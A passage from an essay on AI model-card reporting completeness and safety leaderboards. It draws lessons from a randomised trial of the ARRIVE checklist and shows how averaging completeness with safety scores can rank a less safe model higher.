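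A randomised experiment with a similar checklist for animal research had more discouraging results. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,689 manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE. The journal requested a completed checklist for half of them, chosen at random. No published paper in either group fully complied. The only clear improvement was in describing how the animals were housed and cared for, which rose from 52% of papers to 74%.

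The experiment suggests that asking people to fill in a form changes little unless somebody checks the answers. Full compliance with a long checklist is a harsh test, though, and a shorter record might do better. Journal editors can send a paper back, but AI developers publish their own model cards, so nobody can refuse an incomplete one.

Collectors could take on part of that role. Batzner and colleagues have good reason to accept incomplete records, but a collector can accept a score without ranking it. A leaderboard could keep a separate section for safety scores whose direction nobody has confirmed, and give them no rank or colour until the developer or a second reader confirms whether a higher score is safer. Developers care about their place on leaderboards, so they might respond to this faster than to another checklist.

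A complete record can also give a false sense of security. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a card can meet their standard even if the tests it reports are badly flawed, and that nobody should use the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Likewise, Google DeepMind's low marks for reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro don't show that the model was more dangerous than o3 or Claude 4.

The risk grows once completeness becomes a percentage, because a dashboard can then average it with other scores. Suppose one developer completes every entry for a model that gives safe responses 70% of the time, and another completes half of the entries for a model that does so 99% of the time. Averaging completeness and safety gives the first model 85 and the second 74.5, so the less safe model ranks first even though higher is better on both measures.
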